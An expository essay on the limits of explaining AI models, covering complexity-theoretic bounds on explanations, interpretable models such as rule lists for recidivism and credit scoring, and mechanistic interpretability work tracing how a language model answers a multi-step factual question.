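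A page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each, holds 24,000 bits. Fewer than 2 to the power of 24,001 different texts, including shorter ones, fit on it, and each can describe at most one rule. So fewer than one rule in 2 to the power of 1,024,575 has an exact one-page description. A plain table of the decisions, with one bit for each set of answers, takes 44 pages, and almost no rule has an exact description much shorter than that.

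Allowing some mistakes hardly helps. A similar counting argument shows that for almost every rule, no one-page text gives the right decision for more than 60 per cent of possible applicants, compared with about 50 per cent for tossing a coin.

### Learned rules are not random

Almost all of these rules are useless, however, because they approve and refuse applicants without any pattern. A rule's decisions on a thousand applicants would reveal nothing about its decision on the next, so nobody could learn such a rule from past loans. The bank's network predicts well on loans that were not in its training data, so it must have picked up some regularity. The size of the network also shows that its rule is unusual, since its 12,301 parameters, at 32 bits each, take up 393,632 bits, well under half the length of the table.

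This reply gives good reason to expect a short approximate account, but weaker reason to expect a short exact one. The network's success on new loans shows that it roughly follows a pattern for the kinds of people who apply to the bank. Its decisions about unusual applicants may still contain many accidental details, all of which an exact account must include. Even the formula for the clock-addition network did not explain all the variation in that network's outputs.

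### The complexity gap theorem

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a rule, K for short, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that gives the rule's answer for every input. The three-line loan rule takes 44 pages to write out as a table, but a program for it needs only a few lines, so its K is low. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. No general method can calculate K. Writing a program for a rule shows that K is at most that program's length, but a shorter program may exist.

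Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses this measure to set a limit on explanations. He treats an explanation as a second function, *g*, that tries to reproduce the outputs of the model, *f*. His complexity gap theorem states that

if K(*g*) < K(*f*) − *c*, then *g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*) for at least one input *x*

where *c* is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The proof takes one step. If *g* agreed with *f* on every input, the short program for *g* would also be a program for *f*, so K(*f*) could not be larger than K(*g*).

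The theorem is correct, but it guarantees only that a simpler explanation makes at least one mistake. Suppose the bank reverses the three-line rule's decision for 1,000 of the 1,048,576 possible applicants, chosen at random. Stating the new rule exactly means identifying those applicants, which usually takes about 11,500 bits, or half a page. The original three lines are much simpler and still give the right decision for 99.9 per cent of possible applicants.

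Rao states a stronger result for random rules, that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table will almost certainly be wrong in at least a quarter of cases. This can't be right as stated, because a text that lists three quarters of the table and gives the more common decision for the rest is wrong in at most an eighth of cases. His proof does work for explanations up to about 18 per cent of the table's length, or nearly eight pages in the bank's case.

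He also gives a reason for optimism about real data. If a model has 1,000 inputs but the data vary in only about ten independent ways, the length of a good approximate explanation depends on those ten rather than on the number of inputs. The proof assumes that the model's output changes smoothly with its inputs.

### Explaining one decision at a time

Rao points out that an explanation of a model's behaviour near one input never needs to be more complex than an equally accurate explanation of the whole model, and it can be much simpler. An applicant refused by a bank, for example, does not need to know how the bank would treat everyone else.

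The bank's twenty questions show how large the difference can be. Only 21,700 sets of answers differ from the refused applicant's in five places or fewer. The bank's decision on each takes one bit to record, so all 21,700 decisions would fit on one page, even if the bank's rule were completely random.

Rao's own theorem concerns models with continuous inputs. Suppose the bank scales each of its original twenty facts to run from 0 to 1, and the predicted probability of default never changes by more than the distance between two applicants. If the network gives one applicant 0.73, then "about 0.73" is accurate to within 0.05 for everyone within a distance of 0.05. To reach the same accuracy for all applicants, Rao's method divides each input into 45 intervals and records one value for every combination, which makes about 10³³ values. (A simpler description may exist, since his method gives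 only an upper limit.)

He concludes that the complexity of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the neighbourhood's size relative to the permitted error. His proof shows this only when one value is accurate enough for the whole neighbourhood. For larger neighbourhoods, he assumes that a short program can return the right value for each part, but he doesn't count the bits needed to store those values.

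These examples also show that a short, accurate explanation may convey little. "Applicants very like you also get about 0.73" is true, but the applicant can't learn from it what they could change. The page of 21,700 decisions contains that information, but as a string of bits that the applicant would need a computer to search.

### A claim about regulation

Rao argues that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error in those explanations all at once. A sufficiently capable model may be too complex for anyone to understand, in which case any explanation people can understand must differ from it somewhere. He adds that this error stops being negligible as the gap in complexity between the model and the explanation grows.

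That last step fails. If the bank asked forty questions instead of twenty, and reversed the three-line rule for 10,000 randomly chosen sets of answers, listing the exceptions would take nearly twelve pages. But the three-line rule would be wrong for only about one possible applicant in a hundred million. The gap is far wider than with twenty questions and 1,000 exceptions, yet the share of mistakes is far smaller.

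Rao says existing laws may already require the impossible. One of his examples is Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. But a system can meet that requirement without an explanation that matches the system on every input. The theorem also doesn't rule out the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested in the Austrian credit case, which a company can check by rerunning the model with different data. Rao more convincingly recommends that regulators specify how much error they will accept in an explanation, and for what purpose.

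### Perplexity and the length of an explanation

Language models usually choose their outputs partly at random, so a complete explanation has to cover the probabilities of different outputs. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit for models of this kind. It involves three quantities:

- *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts an output. It is 1 divided by the probability that the model gave to the correct output. If that probability was 1/8, the perplexity is 8 and its logarithm in base 2 is 3 bits. (Researchers often average perplexity over the tokens of a text, but Suzuki and Wang apply it to the whole output.)
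- A *completely faithful explanation* is a text from which a fixed program, the interpreter, can calculate the probability of every possible output as precisely as anyone likes.
- The *conditional complexity* of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it when given the input.

Their inequality states that, on average over inputs and correct outputs,

log perplexity + length of the explanation in bits + small terms ≥ conditional complexity of the output

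The small terms are a constant and twice the logarithm of the explanation's length.

The proof uses an explanation to compress the output. With the interpreter's help, a computer can calculate every output's probability from the explanation. It can then assign shorter codes to likelier outputs, making each code about as long as the output's log perplexity. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces the output, so their combined length must be at least that of the shortest such program.

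Suzuki and Wang conclude that when a task is complex and a model performs it well, no explanation of the model can be both completely faithful and short enough for people to interpret. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness, since people rarely want to give up the task, the performance or the interpretability.

### How much length the inequality requires

An output's complexity cannot be much greater than its length, because a program can contain the output and print it. The minimum length of a faithful explanation is therefore low for any single answer. Suppose a language model has memorised a poem and someone asks for its first 1,000 characters, which take up 7,000 bits at 7 bits each. If the model gives this text a probability near 1, the log perplexity is close to zero and the explanation has to supply nearly all the complexity. That takes at most about 1,000 characters, the same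 length as the extract.

For other outputs, the inequality requires even less. If the user asks for the results of 1,000 coin tosses, the output will usually have a complexity of about 1,000 bits. A model that performs this task perfectly gives each sequence a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the log perplexity is also 1,000 bits. The sentence "every sequence is equally likely" is a completely faithful explanation. For the loan network, whose output is a single decision, the inequality sets no useful minimum.

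The constant weakens the limit further, because in Suzuki and Wang's proof it subtracts three times the length of the interpreter. An interpreter of 300 characters at 8 bits each would subtract 7,200 bits, which is more than the complexity of the lines of poetry. A tighter version of the same step would subtract the interpreter's length only about once, but an interpreter that could process explanations in ordinary English would probably be very long.

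The inequality requires more information from a text that has to explain a model's answers to every prompt. If the model has memorised a thousand such extracts, a request for all of them can count as one long input. A completely faithful explanation must then contain almost as much information as the thousand extracts together, which could fill up to 330 pages, or fewer with ordinary compression. A complete explanation of a model that has stored many unrelated facts has to include those facts in some form.

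Suzuki and Wang illustrate the problem with a model of 7 billion parameters. Its weights and code are a completely faithful explanation, but at 8 bits per weight, the weights alone take up 56 billion bits. By their figures, someone reading day and night at 238 words a minute would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so the weights would take 14 years. Although this explanation is far too long to read, the example doesn't show how long the shortest faithful one is. The inequality can't give that length for a real model either, because nobody can calculate the complexity of the model's outputs.

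### Complete faithfulness and shortness

An average user rarely needs a completely faithful explanation. The refused applicant wants to know what mattered in one decision and what would have reversed it. A regulator who asks whether the bank treats men and women alike needs accurate averages over many decisions. Someone who had to guarantee that a model would never produce a certain output would need to cover every input, but even that person could ignore the exact probabilities of harmless outputs. Suzuki and Wang leave open how short an explanation could be if it were only slightly unfaithful, which is the question that matters for most people.

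Both papers use length or complexity as a proxy for how hard an explanation is to understand. Suzuki and Wang argue that an interpretable explanation must be short, but not that every short explanation is interpretable. They consider the objection that people can easily understand some long texts, such as "01" repeated a million times. They reply that any text this regular also has a short equivalent, in this case a one-line program.

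That answer works for repetition, but not for long texts that people use one part at a time. A railway timetable may have no short equivalent, but a passenger can easily find one train in it without memorizing the rest. Similarly, an applicant can follow a path through a decision tree with a million end points by answering twenty questions. Length is therefore a fair test of an account only when a person must take it in all at once.

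A short description, such as the rule of Conway's Game of Life, can take thousands of steps to work through. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, as Suzuki and Wang acknowledge. An explanation that people can follow may therefore need to be much longer than the shortest program.

The length of an explanation also depends on what its reader already knows. "Add the exponents" explains the clock-multiplication network to a mathematician, while someone else would need a lesson on exponents first. In the formal results, this knowledge belongs to the interpreter, whose length the theorems treat as a constant. Teaching people new concepts could therefore shorten the explanations they need without breaking any of these limits. (Whether a simplified account can give real understanding is a separate question.)

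### The cost of finding an explanation

Even when a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer four questions about different kinds of model, all with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output.

| Question about an applicant | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
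|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most *k* answers reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Is there a set of at most *k* answers that settles the decision, whatever the others are? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| Do these particular answers settle the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| How many possible applicants with these answers would the model approve? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

"Easy" means some method always solves the problem in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no such method works for every model of that kind, assuming P ≠ NP or a similar standard conjecture. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

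The first two questions are easy to answer for a linear model because its inputs do not interact. Suppose a points system refuses anyone with 30 points or more, and an applicant has 20 for a missed payment, 18 for high debts, 8 for renting and 6 for applying at night, a total of 52. Removing the largest item leaves 32, so the applicant is still refused. Removing the two largest leaves 14, so the smallest change that reverses the decision involves two answers. If no answer can subtract points, those two items also settle the refusal whatever the other answers are, because they add up to 38. Sorting the items by size therefore answers both questions.

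Sorting does not work for a neural network, because the network can contain any logical formula. For example, a unit can add two yes-or-no inputs (1 for yes, 0 for no), subtract 1, and replace a negative result with 0. It then outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Someone could combine such units with others that reverse an input to build a network that approves an applicant only if the twenty answers solve a difficult logic puzzle. Anyone who could quickly explain every network's decisions could also quickly solve every such puzzle.

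The table partly supports the common view that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than networks, but it also shows that the ranking depends on the question. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is hard even for a decision tree. Barceló and colleagues also found evidence that deeper networks are harder to interpret. If a further conjecture holds and the weights are restricted, finding small changes that reverse a decision is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

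Properties of a whole model can be harder to check than properties of one decision. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) shows that even for a linear model, it is hard to check whether a set of questions settles the decision for every possible applicant. This requires finding out whether any combination of answers to those questions brings the score so close to the cutoff that the remaining answers could change the decision. That is a version of a well-known hard problem, finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total.

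Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) extend this kind of analysis to circuits, the sets of units and connections inside a network that account for parts of its behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* proves that many versions of the search for circuits are computationally hard for ordinary layered networks, and that some remain hard even if an approximate answer is enough. These results also depend on standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP.

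All these hardness results concern the worst case and how the required computation grows as models get larger. They do not show that any particular trained network is hard to explain, and Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation. If applicants answer twenty yes-or-no questions, a computer that makes a million predictions a second can record the model's prediction for every possible applicant in about a second, then use that table to answer any query about the model. With a hundred questions, this would take about 40 million billion years.

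A narrower question may take little computation to answer, even for a large model. Suppose a network has 1,000 yes-or-no inputs and an applicant asks whether changing three or fewer would reverse the decision. The same computer could try all of the roughly 167 million cases in less than three minutes. Counting exactly how many similar applicants the network would approve may be infeasible, but testing 10,000 random ones usually gives the approval percentage to within about one point.

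### Limits on feature attribution

Feature attribution methods explain a prediction by giving each input a score for its contribution. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that a large group of these methods can do no better than random guessing at certain questions about a model's behaviour. The theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, such as the model's average prediction. It is linear if the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. The popular methods SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

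The problem arises even in models with one input. Suppose two models predict default from income alone, both give an applicant 0.73, and both have an average prediction of 0.30. Any complete method must give income a score of +0.43 in both cases. But a small raise might lower the applicant's predicted risk to 0.60 in one model and increase it to 0.80 in the other, so the applicant cannot tell from the score whether a raise would help.

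The theorems assume the model comes from a group varied enough to include pairs like this. Neural networks easily meet that condition, but linear models don't. In a linear model, a raise has the same effect at every income, so someone who knows the baseline can often work out that effect from the score. The result also depends on what the user wants to know. The +0.43 correctly measures how far the prediction is from the average, and it fails only when someone uses it to predict the effect of a change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first and then running the model on inputs suited to it, which can give a more direct answer.

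### Which demands are impossible

Mathematically, no exact account of everything a model does can be shorter than the model's own shortest description, so no future tool or cleverer reader could produce one. For almost all possible rules, that description is longer than a page, so no exact account fits on one. This opacity is inherent for anyone who needs an exact account but can take in only a page, and it comes from both the mathematics of the rule and the limits of the reader.

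It is much harder to show that a particular trained network is one of these cases. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that, from any consistent set of axioms, nobody can prove that a particular object's complexity exceeds a certain limit. So even if the loan network's rule can't be stated in one page, we may be unable to prove it.

Limits are easier to prove for explanations that must take a particular form. For example, one sentence can state a rule that refuses anyone who answers yes to an odd number of the twenty questions, but a decision tree for that rule needs 1,048,576 end points, because changing any one answer reverses the decision.

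If the conjectures behind them are true, the hardness results rule out a fast method that works for every network. The attribution theorems rule out using certain scores to answer certain questions. The bank can still give the refused applicant a short, accurate answer. With twenty yes-or-no questions on the application, it can try every possible change and tell the applicant in one sentence the smallest one that would have led to approval.

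## When a simpler model can do the same job

These limits apply to explanations of a model the bank already has. The bank could replace its network with a model that people can read. If the replacement predicted defaults just as well, the network's opacity would be practical rather than inherent, because it would result from the bank's choice of model.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued for using interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She calls it a myth that more accurate models are always harder to interpret. She says simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data form a table with meaningful columns, such as income and missed payments.

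Rudin also argues that a post hoc explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect one could replace the model. Even when the explanation matches the model's predictions, it may give the wrong reasons for them. In many American datasets, for example, race is correlated with age and criminal record, so an explanation that mentions race could match the outputs of a model that uses only age and record. This is a good objection to explanations of a whole model, but a weaker one to explanations of single decisions, which need not summarise the rest of the model.

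### Many models that fit equally well

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described the *Rashomon effect*, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the *Rashomon set* as every model *f* in some class for which

error of *f* on the training data ≤ lowest error in the class + *θ*

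where *θ* is a margin that the researcher chooses. If the best model is wrong about 20 per cent of past loans and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong about 21 per cent or fewer. The more models it contains, the likelier it is that one of them is simple.

The set tends to grow when outcomes are noisy, that is, partly random given the inputs, as when a careful borrower defaults after an accident. Suppose one rule is wrong about 10 per cent of borrowers and a simpler one about 15 per cent. If chance then reverses the outcome for a fifth of all borrowers, the first rule is wrong about 26 per cent (four fifths of its old errors plus a fifth of its old successes) and the simpler one about 29 per cent. The gap has shrunk from five points to three. If the set includes every rule within four points of the best, the simpler rule now belongs to it.

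Noise also makes models harder to compare. Semenova and colleagues prove that random errors in the outcomes increase the variance of a model's results, which rises from 0.09 to 0.19 for the first rule. Models that fit a noisy sample closely then tend to do worse on new cases. Engineers who notice this switch to a simpler class of models. In 19 datasets, the researchers found that simpler classes contain a larger share of good models. When they added noise to four real datasets, the standard method for choosing the size of a decision tree picked smaller trees.

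This argument makes a simple, accurate model likely but does not guarantee one. Simple models must also be able to approximate the complex ones, as Rudin (2025) states in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. The amount of data matters too, because random variation averages out in large samples. A bank with a million past loans can detect patterns that a bank with a thousand could not distinguish from chance.

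### Three rules for predicting reoffending

The best-known example concerns COMPAS, the American courts' risk score that ProPublica studied. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used records from Broward County, Florida, to produce this alternative:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict reoffending within two years.
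2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict reoffending.
4. Otherwise, predict no reoffending.

Their program, CORELS, looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of wrong predictions + *λ* × number of rules

If *λ* is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. CORELS saves time by discarding a partial list once it can show that no completion would beat the best list so far. It usually finds the best list within seconds and proves it is the best within about ten minutes. The proof covers only lists built from a given set of conditions and scored on the training data, so it does not rule out a more accurate model of another kind.

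| | Rule list | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Age, sex and number of prior offences | Answers to 137 questions, including whether a parent has been in jail |
| Size | Three rules and a default | Secret formula |
| Output | Yes or no | Score from 1 to 10 |
| Accuracy | About the same as COMPAS | About 65 per cent |

About 48 per cent of the 7,214 people in the Broward County data reoffended within two years, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would be right about 52 per cent of the time. The long questionnaire creates more opportunities for error. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the answers, about three in four forms will contain a mistake.

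However, COMPAS is a weak test of whether complexity helps. Rudin points out that its documentation suggests people could understand the formula if the company published it, so its opacity comes from secrecy. The comparison with random forests is more relevant, because they are complex and the rule lists were just as accurate. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports accuracies of 64 per cent for lay people who received feedback, 65 per cent for COMPAS and 68 per cent for a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. All these methods are wrong about roughly a third of people, as one would expect if much of the outcome is random.

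### The accuracy gap in 2026

Results from 2026 make it hard to maintain Rudin's 2025 claim that complex neural networks had not "made a dent" in many noisy problems "because they can't". Tabular foundation models are large networks trained in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. A bank, for example, can give such a model its past loans and a new application, and the model makes a prediction without any change to its parameters.

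Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loans. A foundation model called TabPFN-3 came first with an average AUC of 0.764, ahead of 0.750 for CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. In further tests they varied the amount of data and the share of borrowers who defaulted:

| Test | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
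|---|---|---|---|
| 750 loans (nine datasets) | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.700 |
| 15 per cent default (six large datasets) | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| 0.25 per cent default (the same six) | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |

In the second test, TabPFN-3 would rate the defaulter as riskier in about 78 of 100 pairs of borrowers where one defaulted and the other repaid. Logistic regression would do so in about 72, a difference that would matter to a large lender.

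CatBoost's results fit the argument from noise, because it clearly beats logistic regression when it has many defaults to learn from, but not when data or defaults are scarce. TabPFN-3's results fit less well, because it stays ahead of logistic regression even then. This is probably because it has already learned common patterns from other tables, so it depends less on the bank's small, noisy sample. Baesens and colleagues suspected that such prior learning would help, but their benchmark does not establish that it caused the advantage. A simple model that matches TabPFN-3 may still exist, but 750 loans may be too few to find it.

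Logistic regression did better on one measure, the average predicted default rate. Its average was almost exactly right, while TabPFN-3's was too low in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average. Banks can correct this bias afterwards.

Broader comparisons use *improvability*, which the technical report *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than a given method's error. In the October 2026 leaderboards that *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces, average improvability over 98 classification datasets was 32 per cent for tuned linear models, 23 per cent for XGBoost (another method based on many trees) and 10 per cent for the leading foundation model. On 44 datasets where the task was to predict a number, the averages were 25, 10 and 4 per cent respectively.

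These percentages can make a small difference look large. If error means one minus the AUC, a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 halves it. Also, the only readable models among the 41 methods are linear. Rudin's simple models are ones that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, including small optimised trees and *generalised additive models*. A generalised additive model draws a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so it can represent a risk that falls with age and then levels off, which a linear model cannot. The leaderboards therefore don't measure the gap between the best readable model and the best model of any kind, but it is probably smaller than they suggest.

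Researchers are also trying to bring the accuracy of interpretable models closer to that of opaque ones. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable. It beat other interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested and matched XGBoost on two. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses opaque models to choose which combinations of inputs to include in an interpretable model.

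Foundation models also seem more complex than they need to be. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, replaced half the processing blocks in each of eight models with a single linear step. Across 163 standard datasets, no model's median loss in AUC exceeded 0.002. When they kept only one block, most of the models had their largest average loss on a dataset whose labels follow a logical rule, without noise that could obscure the loss. The shortened models are still far too large to read, so simplifying a model does not necessarily make it interpretable.

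### Images, speech and text

The argument from noise gives little reason to expect simple models to work well on images, because the correct label for a clear photograph of a chair is not a matter of chance. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate such problems. Speech recognition is similar, since a clear recording of the word "yes" nearly always has one correct transcription.

Designers can still make part of an image model's reasoning visible. In *Shaking up the dogma*, the philosophers Grote and Buchholz describe a network by Barnett and colleagues that classifies masses in mammograms. It learns typical parts of images, compares parts of a new mammogram with them, and shows the doctor where and how closely they match. Grote and Buchholz report that it is nearly as accurate as the best models. But a deep network still computes the similarity, so a doctor can see that two parts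 matched without knowing what made them match. Grote and Buchholz acknowledge that the meaning of "interpretable" has changed here, from a simple model to one with medical knowledge built in.

Rudin also treats language as a problem without noise. That may be right for some tasks, such as identifying the language of a sentence, but not for open-ended writing. Many words could follow "The bank refused the", so predicting the next one is very noisy. Noise alone doesn't make a simple model good enough, though. Tables that record how often short sequences of words occur are simple, but they produce far worse text than large networks. They cannot approximate a network that draws on a huge number of facts and patterns, and there is enough text to learn many of those patterns despite the noise. Nobody has built a language model that people can read through and that writes nearly as well as the large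 networks, so choosing a readable model currently means losing a lot of accuracy.

### Readable models that people do not understand

Even for tabular data, a supposedly interpretable model may be too big to understand. Rudin notes that older methods may produce 200 logical conditions where five would be equally accurate. One of the loan datasets in the study by Baesens and colleagues has 2,986 variables, which they compressed into at most 99 mixtures before fitting any model. A logistic regression on those mixtures is simple in form, but a loan officer could not say what any of its weights means. So logistic regression in that study is sometimes less accurate without being easier to understand.

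Rudin replies that engineers should look for small models, or for large ones that produce a short reason for each case. Finding a small model can be computationally hard and may require experts to choose good inputs, so predictions may remain opaque for practical reasons even when a readable model exists.

A small model can also be nonintuitive, like the points system that penalised night-time applications. Under the Broward County rules, a woman of 22 with three prior offences counts as a likely reoffender, but a woman of 20 with the same record does not. No rule applies to the younger woman, because the first covers only men, the second starts at age 21 and the third requires more than three offences. The list contains no reason to think she is safer. Few people in the data were under 21, so a rule for women like her would probably have corrected too few mistakes to justify lengthening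 the list.

Someone could also ask why the court should use this list rather than another model in the Rashomon set. Two models that are each wrong about a third of people may be wrong about different people. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* generated 350 nearly optimal logistic regressions from six yes-or-no facts about people in the Broward County data. If some of these models would class a defendant as high-risk and others as low-risk, the defendant could understand the chosen model perfectly and still reasonably object to the choice.

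### Whether the trade-off is real

Requiring a model to be readable cannot raise the highest accuracy possible in principle, because the best model in a larger class that includes all the readable ones is at least as accurate as the best readable model. The requirement may not lower that accuracy either, and with limited data it can improve the model engineers find in practice by keeping them from fitting noise.

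Grote and Buchholz say they know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. A proof would be difficult because interpretability has no single definition. In their view, a genuine trade-off requires two goals that cannot both be met and a hard choice between them. Both goals can be met in predicting reoffending if a model with only three rules is as accurate as any other. They think AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, doesn't involve a hard choice. Scientists want the most accurate predictions and can check them by experiment, so for now they have good reason to put accuracy ahead of understanding.

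Others reject the trade-off because they doubt that interpretability has much value. Grote and Buchholz cite a study in which people could follow a simple model's predictions better but did not make better decisions. They are cautious about such studies because the participants are usually non-experts with little experience of the model.

The choice may be hard in lending. If the bank can use only logistic regression or TabPFN-3, it must weigh more accurate decisions against reasons that applicants can check, and neither goal obviously comes first. Philosophers such as Justin Biddle hold that such choices depend on moral and social values as well as evidence. But the bank may have other options, including a small decision tree or an additive model that nobody has tried on its data.

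Benchmarks may also overstate the conflict, because they compare methods on fixed data. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on any fixed version of the data. Models that the engineers could read helped the team find errors in the records and false assumptions, and correcting these improved accuracy much more than the choice of algorithm did.

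Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid an opaque model when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule would be easier to enforce, because a regulator would not have to prove that no better interpretable model exists. It would also require the bank to try some interpretable models before telling applicants that accuracy requires an opaque one.

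## What researchers have found by looking inside large networks

No readable model writes nearly as well as a large language model, so people have to study the network itself to learn why it gave a particular answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have already explained how small networks do clock arithmetic, but they knew the mathematics in advance. Large language models are the main test of the claim that opacity is only practical, because they have billions of parameters and have learned something about almost every subject people write about.

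### Why single neurons are hard to read

Researchers can start by looking at a network's single units, often called neurons, but many of these seem to respond to several unrelated things. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire recounts the most famous example in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If each neuron responded to only one concept, researchers could name them all and then look up which ones were active for a given answer.

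For years the leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several of them. In an invented example, two neurons represent three concepts:

| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| Poetry | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for Texas, a later part of the network multiplies the two neurons' values by 1 and 0 and adds the results. This gives 1 for a text about Texas and −0.5 for one about poetry or rain, so after negative results are replaced with zero, only the text about Texas gives a positive value. The checks for poetry and rain work the same way, using the numbers in their own rows. If a text is about all three, the values in each column add up to zero and the information is lost. The method works because most texts involve very few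 of the concepts a network has learned. But someone who examined only neuron 1 would see its value change with Texas, poetry and rain, and would struggle to say what it represents.

### Extracting features

If concepts overlap in this way, researchers have to separate them before they can read them. One tool for this is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to reproduce the first network's activations (the values it computes for a given input). The autoencoder turns the activations into a code and then turns the code back into activations. Its code has many units, called features, but training penalises it for using more than a few at a time. It adjusts the autoencoder to lower

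reconstruction error + *λ* × penalty for active features

where *λ* sets how heavily the penalty counts. In the example above, the ideal code would have one feature for each row of the table, and a text about Texas would activate only the first.

Nothing in this formula rewards features that people can understand, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, but many features are still understandable. People or other models name each feature afterwards by looking for what the passages that activate it most strongly have in common.

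A *transcoder* is similar, but it learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input, so it imitates a step of the computation. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a version whose features read from one layer and can contribute to every later one. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, they trained a transcoder with 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active on each token.

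Putting the transcoder in place of the layers it imitates produces a *replacement model*, which is easier to read than the original but less accurate. The best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. (The test left out prompts where the original was wrong or very confident.)

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these methods to study how Haiku completes the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer, or it might first represent the state as Texas and then find the capital. They investigated in four steps:

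1. They ran the prompt and recorded which features were active. Wherever the replacement model's values differed from the original's, they added an error term to make up the difference, so that the two agreed exactly on this prompt. They also fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token.
2. They calculated how much each feature contributed to each later one, by multiplying its activation by the weight of the connection. A feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1. The features and their contributions form an *attribution graph*.
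3. They removed the parts of the graph that had little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and error terms and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained, but the result can still have tens of thousands of connections.
4. They grouped features with related meanings by hand.

In the simplified graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model name a capital. Together these lead to the answer "Austin". The graph also connects Dallas directly to Austin, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

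The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in the original:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens and "say a capital" barely changes; the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" barely changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model completes the phrase with something other than a capital |
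| Replace "Texas" with "California", using features from a prompt about Oakland | The model answers "Sacramento" |

Replacing Texas with California gives the best evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not lead to Sacramento. Some of the other checks are weaker than they look, because the method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, and effects before that layer are therefore bound to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's final answer, which the method does not guarantee.

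A reader of this account can predict what the model will do in a new case, such as when researchers insert features for another state, which a clerk who had checked every multiplication could not do. The opacity of this part of the answer was therefore practical.

### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and they add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. This estimate is a rough judgement by the people who developed the method, about prompts they chose themselves, so the share for ordinary use could be quite different. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) attributes a figure of about 35 per cent to the Anthropic research, but the figure in the original report is a quarter.

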